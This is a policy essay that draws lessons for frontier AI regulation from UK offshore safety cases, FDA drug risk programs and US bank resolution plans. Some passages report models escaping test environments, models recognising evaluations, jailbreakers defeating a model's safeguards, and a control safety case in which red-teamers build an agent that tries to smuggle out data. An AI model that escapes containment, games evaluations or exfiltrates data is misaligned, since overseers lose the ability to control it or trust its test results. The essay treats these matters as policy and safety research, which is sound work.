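| Trigger | What the operator must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Routine review | Review the whole case and send the regulator a summary | At least every five years |
| Material change to the installation | Submit a revised case and wait for acceptance | Usually three months before the change |
| Order from the regulator, with reasons | Submit revisions; the regulator can suspend the case, and so stop work, if it rejects them | By a deadline of at least 28 days |
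| Activity that significantly raises the risk of a major accident | Reduce the risk, stopping the activity if necessary | Notify the regulator within 24 hours of acting |

According to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, the routine review should show that the case is still "fundamentally sound". The second row would matter most to an AI developer. If the developer in the earlier example already had an accepted case when it discovered the biological weapons risk on March 1, its new filter and tighter account checks would probably count as a material change. Under these rules, it could not then release the model before June 1 unless the regulator agreed to a shorter wait.

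### How the regulator used its power to refuse

By the 1995 deadline, HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations and refused none, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. HSE had bargained with companies before making these decisions, so the lack of refusals need not mean that it approved cases without scrutiny. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) says that assessors sent companies written objections, ranked by severity. By the end of March 1995, they had sent 13 that a company had to resolve before acceptance and 575 that might prevent acceptance. Companies had resolved 545 of the 588.

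Some objections led to physical changes. The owner of one floating platform replaced six mooring lines after HSE questioned whether they might fail. Another company promised heat protection for the routes to its lifeboats. The owner of one drilling rig could not show that the risks to its crew were tolerable and would not commit to upgrades, so the owner withdrew its case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. The count of refusals does not include this withdrawal.

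The operator therefore wrote the plan, but it negotiated with an official who could keep the installation shut. Under the consultation model described earlier, a developer could respond to all 588 objections without changing its plan.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The sufficiency test comes from general British safety law, which requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually say that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an employer weighs a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

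The imagined model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm passed the FRONTIER Act's test because its benefits exceeded the expected harm. A $200 million safeguard that halves the chance would reduce the expected harm by 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion. The safeguard costs one twenty-fifth of that reduction, so the developer must add it. The developer can't leave it out just because the model is beneficial overall, as an oil company can't leave out a fire wall just because its platform is profitable.

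The word "grossly" matters when the comparison is closer. Suppose the developer could keep adding safeguards at $200 million each, and each one halved the chance that remained.

| Safeguard | Chance of catastrophe afterwards | Expected harm removed | Cost as a multiple of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5% | $5 billion | 0.04 |
| Fifth | 0.03% | $313 million | 0.64 |
| Sixth | 0.016% | $156 million | 1.28 |
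| Seventh | 0.008% | $78 million | 2.56 |
| Eighth | 0.004% | $39 million | 5.12 |

Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the developer would have to add only the first five safeguards. British law does not set the multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but if a regulator set it at three, the developer would also have to add the sixth and seventh.

This test is less sensitive to poor estimates than a comparison of total benefits with total risks. The first safeguard saves more than it costs as long as the original chance of catastrophe is above 0.04%. If one team put that chance at 1% and another at 3%, they would disagree about whether the model passes the FRONTIER Act's test, but they would agree that the developer must add the safeguard. They would still have to agree roughly on how much the safeguard reduces the risk.

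ALARP does not set a maximum level of risk. A model with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe would satisfy it if no affordable measure could reduce the chance further. British practice therefore also limits the risk to any individual. *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), a critique aimed at American readers, puts the limit at a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for a worker and says that operators do not have to spend more than $1.5 million per life saved. It calls these standards "far more lax" than comparable US law. The spending figure seems to conflict with the gross disproportion rule, under which an operator may have to spend more than the value of the harm it prevents. The risk limit is certainly high, however, and officials designed it for people who choose dangerous work. An AI regulator would need a separate limit for a public that has not accepted the risk.

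### What evaluations found

The most cited figure is a 70% reduction in risk. HSE took it from 13 safety cases that estimated risk before and after planned improvements. Expected deaths across the 13 installations were 4 a year before the work and 1.19 after it. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. The figures were forecasts based on the operators' calculations, and HSE warned that commercial changes, other laws and the shock of Piper Alpha had probably contributed to the reduction.

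Researchers at Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies for HSE to try to separate these causes. Nine said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, and ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. Of 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% felt more confident that companies were managing or reducing risks because every installation would need an accepted safety case. Almost a quarter wrongly believed that a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE. The researchers estimated that complying had cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range the government had forecast.

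Acheampong and colleagues examined what happened afterwards, using records of oil and gas leaks from 1995 to 2011. After adjusting for water depth and the number, age, type and location of installations, they found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year, which compounds to roughly 40% over the period. They also report a 21% reduction, but they appear to have misread a result of about 0.21 fewer leaks a year in each group of installations.

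Their study does not show that safety cases caused the decline. It has no comparison group, its data begin after the regulations took effect, and the trend is no longer statistically significant once the model includes the oil price. The timing also weakens the case for a causal link, because their year-by-year estimates barely move until 2005 and then drop by about 40% by 2008 (with an implausible jump in 2011). The revised regulations of 2005 may have helped, or companies may have needed a decade to replace old equipment, but the data cannot separate these explanations. Vinnem (2023) notes in *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels* that fatal accidents also became rarer worldwide, so Britain might have improved under its old rules too.

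Supporters of safety cases often point to the United States, where the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the largest oil spill in US waters. Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* reports that the disaster led to calls for the United States to replace its detailed rules with something closer to the British system. An independent British review found that the UK system already had key features missing from the American one. One very rare accident can't establish which country's rules work better, though it is reasonable to learn from the comparison.

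Official support for safety cases remains firm. HSE's 2020 review, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, recommended keeping the regulations of the same name. The review relied mainly on surveys, interviews and workshops with companies, safety representatives and regulators. These participants did not think that the 2015 changes in particular had made workers safer.

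More recent evidence is mixed. The industry body OEUK reported in *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) that 2024 was the fifth year in a row without a major leak, although injury rates rose. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) warned that inspectors still find serious failures to isolate equipment properly, the same kind of fault that destroyed Piper Alpha.

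### Safety cases as paperwork

The best-known failure of a safety case concerned a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the design flaws behind the fire. But the people involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and treated the case as a way to document this. BAE Systems presented the work as finished when about 40% of the hazards were still open.

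The danger is greatest when the company that writes the case wants to conclude that its installation is safe. Its staff can collect evidence of safety and stop looking before they find evidence against it. This can be harder to notice in a long document, because few readers will check all of it.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, focus them on the main risks and have people who know the equipment write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming safety. Defenders of the offshore system can point out that the Nimrod had no equivalent of HSE. The ministry operated the aircraft, commissioned the safety case and approved it, whereas an oil company must convince an outside body. HSE argued in 1995 that companies examine their installations more thoroughly when they know that a regulator will test the result. One manager told the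 Aberdeen researchers that the regulations had "forced us to go back to first principles".

Outside review reduces the problem but has not removed it. In its inspections, HSE (2025) found independent checks that often confirmed only that the company had done its own checks, without establishing that the equipment was in good condition. It also found operators that did not follow their safety cases, particularly on ageing installations.

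Charles Woolfson worried instead that companies would use their freedom to weaken the standards themselves. In *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, he argued that the industry had effectively vetoed successive regulations in talks with the regulator and dismissed specific targets as old-fashioned. Managers in the Aberdeen survey complained of the opposite, a drift back towards detailed rules. HSE had some reason for that drift, because its assessors had found no meaningful performance standards for fire and gas detection, a gap that 1995 regulations addressed. A company can argue that its fire protection is adequate only if there is some agreement on what fire protection should achieve, and AI developers have even fewer such standards for their safeguards.

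### Proposals for AI developers

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes introducing safety cases for AI in stages. Developers would first tell the government about planned frontier training runs. Later, they might have to submit a safety case for a run, covering the model's expected capabilities, the project's security and the plans for testing. Eventually, a run could need a regulator's approval, as some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches do. Regulators could also decide whether to authorise the release of potentially high-risk models. Developers that refused to take part would be barred from accumulating the advanced chips they need.

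Approval before training is stricter than the offshore rules, which give the regulator only a right to comment at the design stage. The lighter approach can be defended because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it exists, so a regulator would be judging a forecast. But an unreleased model can already cause harm, unlike an unfinished platform, which contains no oil. The models that broke out of test environments in 2026 did so before any regulator would have seen a release application, so the approval before release required by the MONITOR Act would come too late to prevent accidents of that kind.

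Belfield expects little extra burden because developers already assess risks before an expensive training run. The offshore experience suggests this is too optimistic, since companies there had to pay for the improvements the process required as well as for the documents.

Researchers have started to write example safety cases. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer and colleagues have testers measure how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards, then use the result to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up and how much harm the rest might do. This method would suit the imagined biological filter and give a regulator the before-and-after comparison that ALARP requires.

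Risk estimates for frontier AI would be much less reliable than those for an oil platform. Offshore analysts can draw on records of 4,294 leaks between 1992 and 2012, but HSE still questioned the data behind some estimates, such as those for ship collisions. AI has no comparable record. A regulator could still compare safeguards and require every one that is clearly worth its cost, but it would struggle to enforce a ceiling on the total risk.

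Unlike corrosion on a platform, people trying to get around an AI system's safeguards actively search for weaknesses. Researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, so a safety case could become outdated almost as soon as the regulator accepted it. Developers also update their models and connect them to new tools far more often than oil companies rebuild platforms. A three-month wait for each material change would either halt much of their work or push them to argue that few changes are material. A safety case for AI would need continuous monitoring and stated conditions under which it no longer holds. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for developers to state such conditions.

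Loss of control is the hardest risk to cover, because the system being tested may affect the result. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports that leading models could distinguish tests from real use well above chance. Good behaviour in a test that a model has recognised is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Korbak and colleagues try to make a safety case that doesn't rely on the model's good behaviour. They imagine a company using an AI agent internally and ask whether its security measures would stop the agent if it tried to smuggle out data. Human testers build a version of the agent that does try, and the company measures how often it succeeds. The argument depends on the testers finding attacks at least as good as the agent's own. This is plausible if the model is worse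 than its testers at devising such attacks, but it becomes harder to defend as models improve and the safety case matters more.

A regulator would need experts who could challenge arguments like this. *Lessons from the North Sea* doubted that the United States could run a safety case regime offshore, because it had only 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. There are far fewer frontier AI companies to supervise, so expertise may be a bigger problem than staff numbers. HSE could hire engineers who had worked on oil platforms for decades, but most people with comparable experience of frontier models work for the developers whose cases they would have to judge.

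## Risk programs for dangerous drugs in the United States

Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug that works well but can kill patients, it may require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a plan that goes beyond the warnings on the label. The FDA considers whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks with the plan in place, whereas Britain's offshore regulator considers whether an operator has taken every precaution worth its cost. Congress created REMS in 2007, after doctors linked the painkiller Vioxx to many deaths from heart attack and stroke.

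### How FDA and a company settle a plan

Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, FDA decides whether a drug needs a plan, and the company writes it. FDA must consider how many people are likely to use the drug, how serious their disease is, how much the drug should help, how long treatment lasts, how serious the side effects are, and whether the active ingredient is new. The company submits its proposed plan with its application to sell the drug. FDA can also require a plan for a drug already on sale if a danger emerges.

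The mildest plans rely on a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The strictest contain "elements to assure safe use", which the FDA can require only if it would otherwise refuse or withdraw the drug. For example, it may require prescribers and pharmacies to get special certification, or pharmacists to see a safe laboratory result before dispensing the drug. These measures must not unduly burden patients' access, especially for people who are seriously ill or live far from a clinic.

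The law requires talks between the FDA and the company but barely describes them. The FDA must review a proposal promptly and, "if necessary, promptly initiate discussions" with the company. The deadlines apply to the steps around the talks.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Company proposes a plan for a drug already on sale | Usually 120 days after FDA's notice |
| FDA acts on a proposed plan or change | 180 days, or 60 for a minor change |
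| Review board hears a dispute | One of its next two regular meetings, held at least monthly |
| Board makes a recommendation | 5 days after the hearing |
| FDA decides the dispute | 7 days after the recommendation, or by its deadline for the drug application if that is later |
| Company assesses whether the plan is working | By 18 months, by 3 years and in the seventh year |

If the dispute concerns a drug that FDA has not yet approved, the company uses the agency's internal appeals process. In other cases it can go to the Drug Safety Oversight Board, a panel of scientists and clinicians who work for the federal government. FDA staff who reviewed the drug cannot sit on the panel. The board hears both sides, and FDA publishes the transcript, without trade secrets, within 90 days. The company can contest particular measures but not the decision that the drug needs a plan. FDA makes the final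 decision, but the two sides can settle at any point before then.

A company can propose to change or drop any part of an approved plan if it gives an adequate rationale. FDA can also require the company to propose a change, either to ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks or to reduce the plan's burden on the health system.

### Clozapine before 2015

Clozapine treats schizophrenia that has not responded to other drugs. In 1975, six months after it went on sale in Finland, 17 patients lost nearly all the white blood cells that fight infection, and eight of them died (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*). Several countries withdrew the drug.

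FDA approved clozapine in 1989 because it helped patients whom other drugs had not helped. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (Farchione, 2024) cites a trial in which 30% of people who had already tried at least three other antipsychotics responded to clozapine, compared with 4% on an older drug. As a condition of approval, patients had to join a registry and have weekly blood tests, and pharmacists could supply only enough tablets to last until the next test.

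The tests let doctors stop the drug before an infection took hold. Between February 1990 and April 1991, 73 American patients developed the blood condition, now called severe neutropenia, and two died. Later studies of patients who had regular tests found a death rate of 6% or less among those with the condition, far below the rate in Finland. Treatments for the condition also improved, so the tests may not explain the whole difference, but no serious participant in the later debate argued that the tests were useless.

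The FDA relaxed the testing schedule as it learned that most cases occur in the first few months. From 1998, patients needed a test only every two weeks after the first six months, and from 2005 only monthly after the first year. Meanwhile, paperwork grew because each new generic version came with its own registry, and by 2015 there were six registries.

In September 2015, the FDA replaced all six with a single REMS. It also lowered the blood counts at which doctors had to interrupt treatment and set separate limits for people whose counts are naturally low, many of them from ethnic minorities. *Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias. Developments, genetics, ethnicity and disparity* describes the new limits as equally safe and estimates that over 80% of patients barred from clozapine under British rules could resume treatment under the American ones.

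### A plan that FDA never fully enforced

The new system had to enrol about 50,000 prescribers, 28,000 pharmacies and 90,000 patients. Its website failed within months, and FDA told pharmacists to keep dispensing without the required checks. The manufacturers relaunched the system in November 2021 with a new contractor, and everyone had to enrol again. Callers waited so long for help that FDA suspended the checks a second time. The table shows which requirements FDA enforced.

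| Requirement | November 2015 | May 2016 | February 2019 | November 2021 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is in the registry | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Acceptable blood result on file, or the prescriber's reason for continuing | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Prescriber and pharmacy have certification | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Blood result is up to date | No | No | No | No | No |

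The last row describes the core of the plan. In 2016, the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would not receive clozapine if the system required an up-to-date result. Patients who stop taking a drug that works for them risk relapse and a return to hospital, so full enforcement would have harmed many of the people the plan was meant to protect.

FDA had trouble measuring that harm. It first told its advisers that full enforcement could have delayed or stopped treatment for over 45,000 patients a year. In a correction, FDA (2024) withdrew the estimate and reported instead that exceptions to the rules had allowed 64,208 patients to get the drug.

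### Why FDA removed the plan

In 2023, the FDA announced a full re-evaluation to determine whether blood tests still mattered and whether doctors would order them without the REMS.

Among 6,488 veterans who started clozapine between 1999 and 2023, 0.4% developed severe neutropenia within a year. One veteran died of it, and it may have contributed to another's death.

The evidence on doctors was less reassuring. About 70% of the veterans had at least 21 tests in their first six months, close to the weekly schedule. But in insurance records covering a much wider population, the share of treatment episodes with no test in the first six months rose from 16% in 2010–2015 to 20% in 2015–2019 and 22% in 2020–2021. The rise began when the new system was failing, which suggests the old registries may have done some good, but the data cannot separate their effect from other changes over the decade.

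According to Farchione, neither FDA nor the manufacturers could determine what the clozapine REMS had contributed to safety, because it had never been fully in force. The Clozapine Product Manufacturers Group (2024) argued that the program gave participants a way to document compliance. However, only an estimated 65% to 75% of patients had taken part since early 2023.

In November 2024, FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that doctors and pharmacists did not need to record and verify blood results through the REMS for the drug to be used safely. They rejected the program's training requirement by the same margin. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) records the majority's view that the rules obstructed access without adding much safety, and that doctors already monitor other dangerous drugs without such a system. Psychiatric News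 (2024) reported that one adviser, Sascha Dublin, hoped for monitoring without a "punitive and technocratic approach". The one member who voted to keep the blood records saw a role for them in the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest. Limiting the records to those weeks would have removed most of the burden, but about a fifth of the veterans' severe cases occurred after more than two years of treatment.

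Doctors who prescribed clozapine viewed its risk program more favorably than the advisers did. In *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*, a survey of 196 physicians by Sarpatwari, Lu and colleagues (2025), about two-thirds thought the program's positives outweighed its negatives, though 60% said the testing rules often delayed treatment. The survey left out doctors who did not prescribe clozapine, including any whom the rules had deterred.

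In February 2025, FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in its risk program for clozapine, as Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) reported, and it formally removed the program on June 13. The change ended only the system for checking that blood tests took place. FDA (2025) still recommends the same tests and keeps its most prominent warning on the drug's label.

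### What the plan cost patients in access

About 148,000 Americans received clozapine outside hospitals in 2023, while an estimated 814,000 to 1.2 million had schizophrenia that resisted other drugs, so at most about 18% of the people who might have benefited were taking it. The REMS explains only part of that shortfall. *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* cites a study in which frequent blood draws were the main reason patients stopped taking the drug, and patients still need them.

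Early evidence on removing the clozapine risk program is mildly encouraging. Preusch and colleagues used electronic health records to follow about 200,000 patients from January 2024. After February 2025, the average rate of new clozapine prescriptions rose from 9.9 to 15.0 per 10,000 patient-months, and by April 2026 the rate had reached 26.5. The share of patients with a current prescription rose from 6% to 7%.

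The rate rose only because the number of patients in the records fell faster than the number of new clozapine patients, which dropped from an average of 154 a month to 140. If the people who remained in the records were sicker or in closer contact with their doctors, the rate could have risen without any change in prescribing habits. The study also had no comparison group, and it counted prescriptions rather than infections or deaths. It is still unknown whether patients are less safe without the REMS.

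### What the inspector general found

As with clozapine, FDA often did not know what effect its plans had. *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined the system as a whole. FDA had approved 199 plans between 2008 and 2011. The inspector general studied 49 for which a company's assessment had fallen due and FDA had supplied its review.

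| Strictest measure in the plan | Met all goals | Did not | FDA could not tell | FDA made no finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet for patients | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Communication with doctors | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Elements to assure safe use | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| All plans | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 49 |

Only one of the 19 strictest plans met all its goals. The other 18 may still have protected patients, because a plan could fail if patients did badly in a survey about the drug's risks. Poor awareness among patients was a problem in 14 of the 21 plans that fell short. The inspector general relied on the conclusions of FDA's reviewers without independently checking them.

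The 17 plans that FDA could not judge are more worrying. Companies left requested information out of 23 of the 49 assessments, and FDA could not punish them because the document listing the data it wanted was only a request. The plans themselves were binding, with fines of up to $10 million for continued violations. Ten assessments arrived late, which did break the law, but FDA penalised nobody.

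FDA was also slow, missing its own 60-day target for 28 of the 29 reviews to which the target applied. In the cases where the inspector general could compare successive reviews, 19 of the 22 weaknesses FDA had identified in the first review remained in the second. The law also required FDA to evaluate the strict measures for at least one drug each year, but FDA did so only once in four years.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), which reviewed two plans for opioid painkillers from 2011 to 2017, suggests that these problems lasted. FDA again struggled with poor data, and its comments often arrived too late for companies to act on them before the next assessment. Manufacturers repeatedly missed their targets for training prescribers, and some undermined the training with deceptive marketing. In 2018, FDA changed the goal of one plan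 from reducing addiction, overdose and death to educating prescribers. The new goal was easier to measure, but meeting it revealed less about whether patients were safer. Two opioid plans are too few to represent the whole system, and they faced an unusually hard test because the addiction crisis had many other causes.

### What carries over to AI

FDA has the most influence before a drug goes on sale, because the company earns nothing from the drug until the two sides agree on the plan. An AI regulator with the same power could tell the developer in the earlier example that it would approve only a release to vetted laboratories, and let the developer propose how to vet them. If the regulator received the plan on March 1 and took the full 180 days, the developer would have an answer by August 28.

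A regulator's influence shrinks once people depend on the product. FDA could lawfully have stopped sales of clozapine when the drug's risk program failed, but not without hurting patients. A regulator would face a similar choice over a model that hospitals or banks had built into their work. It would do better to try out the safeguards, and the systems for checking them, before general release.

The inspector general's findings also suggest that the law should make the duty to supply evidence as binding as the plan itself. For a filter that blocks dangerous biological requests, the regulator and the developer could agree before release on how many simulated attacks the developer must run each month and what share may get through. A developer that withheld the results would then be in breach, and the regulator would not have to prove that the filter had failed.

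Congress also had to forbid drug companies from using their safety restrictions to block cheaper generic versions. If large AI developers help design the safeguards that become standard, they could likewise be tempted to favor ones that smaller rivals cannot afford.

FDA's sufficiency test is harder to adapt to frontier AI. It resembles the one in the FRONTIER Act, except that a public agency applies it instead of a private verifier. The test compares benefit with risk, which works for drugs because both are fairly concrete. FDA knew which patients would take clozapine, for what disease and in place of what treatment. A trial had measured the benefit, and a few thousand patients were enough to estimate a risk of around 1%.

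A general-purpose model has no list of uses and no defined group of users. The same model may help a student write an essay, a chemist design a vaccine and a criminal break into a bank, and no trial can measure the combined benefits and harms of all these uses. FDA often could not tell whether its plans were working, even though the harms it feared happened every year. AI has no such record of catastrophes against which to judge developers' plans.

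The risks of drugs and AI also fall on different people. Patients who take clozapine, like offshore workers, accept a danger to themselves, but most victims of an AI-assisted attack would never have used the model. Opioids are a closer parallel because people misuse them deliberately and the drugs reach people without a prescription. FDA struggled to evaluate the plans for opioids.

The drug analogy works better for a model with a restricted purpose. When Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations for defensive security work, its users and intended benefit were known. A regulator could have compared the number of flaws those organisations found and fixed with the risk that one of them would leak or misuse the model. That comparison would not have justified giving the model to everyone.

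## Resolution plans for large US banks

The largest US banks must plan for their own collapse, which may never happen, whereas risk programs for drugs deal with harms that occur every year. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires each of these banks to write a resolution plan, often called a living will, that explains how the bank could fail without damaging the wider economy or needing a government rescue. Two federal agencies review the plan: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. They can penalise a bank for a poor plan only if both reject it.

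### Why banks plan for their own failure

The investment bank Lehman Brothers had not prepared for bankruptcy when it failed in September 2008, which made the disruption worse. According to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)*, the government had few options for a large firm in trouble beyond allowing another unprepared bankruptcy or supporting the firm. It mostly chose support. The main rescue fund gave banks roughly $245 billion, according to Zhang's *Too Scared to Use* (2026). Most of the rescued firms repaid the government with interest, but the public resented covering their losses.

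Congress wanted large banks to be able to go through ordinary bankruptcy instead. A large bank is usually a group of companies under one parent, and the largest groups all plan to put only the parent into bankruptcy. Its shareholders and lenders would bear the losses while the subsidiaries that hold deposits and process payments stayed open. If bankruptcy would do too much damage, the FDIC can take over the parent with the agreement of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary.

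The method depends on good estimates and timing. Suppose a parent has $80 billion in reserve and calculates that its subsidiaries would need $60 billion to keep running after its own bankruptcy. It must send them the money and file for bankruptcy before losses push the reserve below $60 billion. If the subsidiaries actually need $90 billion, they will run short even if the parent acts at once. Many of the agencies' objections have concerned these estimates and the triggers for acting on them.

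### How the agencies judge a plan

eCFR's *Resolution Plans* (2019) applies mainly to banking groups with at least $250 billion in assets. The eight largest US groups file plans every two years, and most others file every three. Agency staff talk to the largest banks while the banks draft their plans, and the agencies normally have 12 months to respond to a finished plan.

A plan is insufficient if it is "not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution" in bankruptcy. A resolution is orderly if it takes a reasonable time and "substantially mitigates" the risk of serious harm to US financial stability. The rule does not define "credible" or say how much risk may remain.

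The agencies sort weaknesses in a plan into two grades. A deficiency "could undermine the feasibility" of the plan, while a shortcoming "raises questions" about its feasibility. Only a deficiency that both agencies recognise can lead to sanctions.

| Stage | What follows |
|---|---|
| Both agencies find a deficiency | The bank must submit a revised plan, normally within 90 days |
| The revision is late, or both agencies find it inadequate | They can jointly impose stricter capital or liquidity requirements, or limit the bank's growth, activities or operations |
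| The bank still has no adequate plan two years later | They can jointly order it to sell assets or businesses, if a sale is necessary for an orderly resolution |

(Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses, and liquidity is cash or anything a bank can quickly turn into cash.)

The resolution plan requirement is weaker than a requirement for acceptance because a bank, unlike a new oil platform, can operate while the agencies review its plan and even after they reject it. If the agencies disagree with each other, the bank avoids sanctions. The plan is also not binding in the crisis it describes, so a bankruptcy court or the FDIC may ignore it.

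### The 2016 round

The first plans, filed in 2012, had significant gaps. The second set often relied on unrealistic assumptions about how customers, investors and regulators would behave in a crisis. The FDIC's board concluded that the plans from all eleven of the largest filers were not credible. The Federal Reserve did not join that finding, so the banks received detailed criticism and another chance to submit credible plans.

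In April 2016, the agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks.

| Bank | Who found the plan not credible | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Both agencies | Poor estimates of subsidiaries' cash needs; unclear triggers for funding them and filing for bankruptcy |
| Bank of New York Mellon | Both agencies | Incomplete list of services its subsidiaries share; doubtful assumptions about a temporary "bridge bank"; slow progress in simplifying its structure |
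| JPMorgan Chase | Both agencies | Poor estimates of cash needs; few realistic options for selling businesses; no fallback for winding down its trading; unclear triggers |
| State Street | Both agencies | Incomplete list of shared services; vague criteria for simplifying its structure; doubtful capital assumptions; poor estimates of cash needs |
| Wells Fargo | Both agencies | Material errors in the plan; incomplete list of shared services; vague criteria for simplifying its structure |
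| Goldman Sachs | FDIC only | Weaknesses in winding down its trading and estimating cash needs |
| Morgan Stanley | Federal Reserve only | Weakness in its cash position |
| Citigroup | Neither | Lesser weaknesses, mainly in its triggers |

The FDIC was stricter with Goldman Sachs and the Federal Reserve was stricter with Morgan Stanley, so neither agency was consistently more lenient. The two expert agencies had coordinated their reviews and applied the same test to the same documents, but they disagreed about a quarter of them.

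The agencies told each of the five banks what it had to fix by October 1. State Street, for example, had to show it would have enough capital during the process to meet the usual standard for a well-capitalised bank. Wells Fargo had to introduce quality control for its plan and list every service its subsidiaries would need, along with the businesses that relied on each service.

Four of the banks fixed their deficiencies. In December, the Federal Reserve and FDIC announced that Wells Fargo had fixed only one of its three, the one involving errors (*Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016). The agencies barred it from setting up international banks or acquiring any non-bank subsidiary, a category that includes wealth advisory firms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Feds slap restrictions on Wells Fargo after finding bank unprepared* (2016). They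 also threatened to freeze the size of its existing non-bank and securities businesses if its next attempt failed.

Wells Fargo said it was disappointed and submitted a revised plan in March 2017. The agencies accepted the changes and lifted the restrictions on April 24, as the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017) reported. The restrictions lasted a little over four months and did not interrupt services to existing customers. The case shows that regulators can put pressure on a firm without closing it, though one case cannot establish how well such penalties work.

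### What repeated feedback achieved

By 2016, the eight banks had done much more than write plans. All of them had signed an agreement that temporarily stops trading partners from ending derivatives contracts when a bank fails. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate.) Many had also changed supplier contracts so that services would continue during a bankruptcy, and had built up long-term debt at the parent company to absorb losses.

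The agencies compiled this list themselves, and other reforms contributed to some of the changes. For example, the Federal Reserve was separately preparing to require the long-term debt. But the agencies had asked for several of the changes in their feedback, and four banks fixed specific faults within six months of the 2016 findings. Most of this would not have happened with a single review in 2012.

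Resolution planning was expensive. Zhang cites an official study which found that, in the first three years, banks spent between 55,000 and about a million working hours a year on their plans, at an annual cost of $500,000 to $105 million. Supporters see this partly as a useful tax on complexity, because a simpler bank can write a simpler plan. Zhang doubts that the tax has much effect on a large bank that goes through the process repeatedly. Even the highest of these costs is small for a bank with trillions of dollars in assets, so the objections probably did more than the expense to change how banks organised their businesses.

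### The split over Citigroup

In later rounds, the agencies tested banks as well as reading their plans. While reviewing Citigroup's 2023 plan, they gave the bank a new scenario and asked it to simulate winding down its derivatives, once at short notice and again after it had time to check its figures. According to a letter from the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2024), Citigroup's systems could not properly incorporate the new assumptions, and unreliable data led to materially wrong estimates of the capital and cash it would need.

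The FDIC called this a deficiency, and the Federal Reserve called it a shortcoming. When the two agencies disagree, the milder finding prevails (Federal Reserve and FDIC, *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review*, 2024). If both had found a deficiency, Citigroup would normally have had 90 days to submit a revised plan. Instead, it had to send a list of repairs by September 2024 and demonstrate them in its next plan, due in July 2025. Citi (2024) responded that it was "fully committed" to fixing the problems and had already needed to speed up its work on data quality.

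Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman, voted against the agency's finding. He argued in *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill* (Hill, 2024) that several enforcement actions already covered the data problems and that Citigroup was working through them. This is a reasonable argument against punishing a bank twice for the same fault, but it concerns the bank's efforts, and a deficiency is supposed to depend on whether the plan would work. The test was loose enough for regulators to judge a plan on either basis.

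In May 2026, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2026) told Citigroup that it had adequately addressed the derivatives weakness, even though the weakness had led only to the milder finding. They relied on Citigroup's plan and on reports from its own risk managers and auditors. Their letter mentions no repeat of the exercise Citigroup had failed, but they did run a different one, in which it found ways to cover a shortage of money at its subsidiaries.

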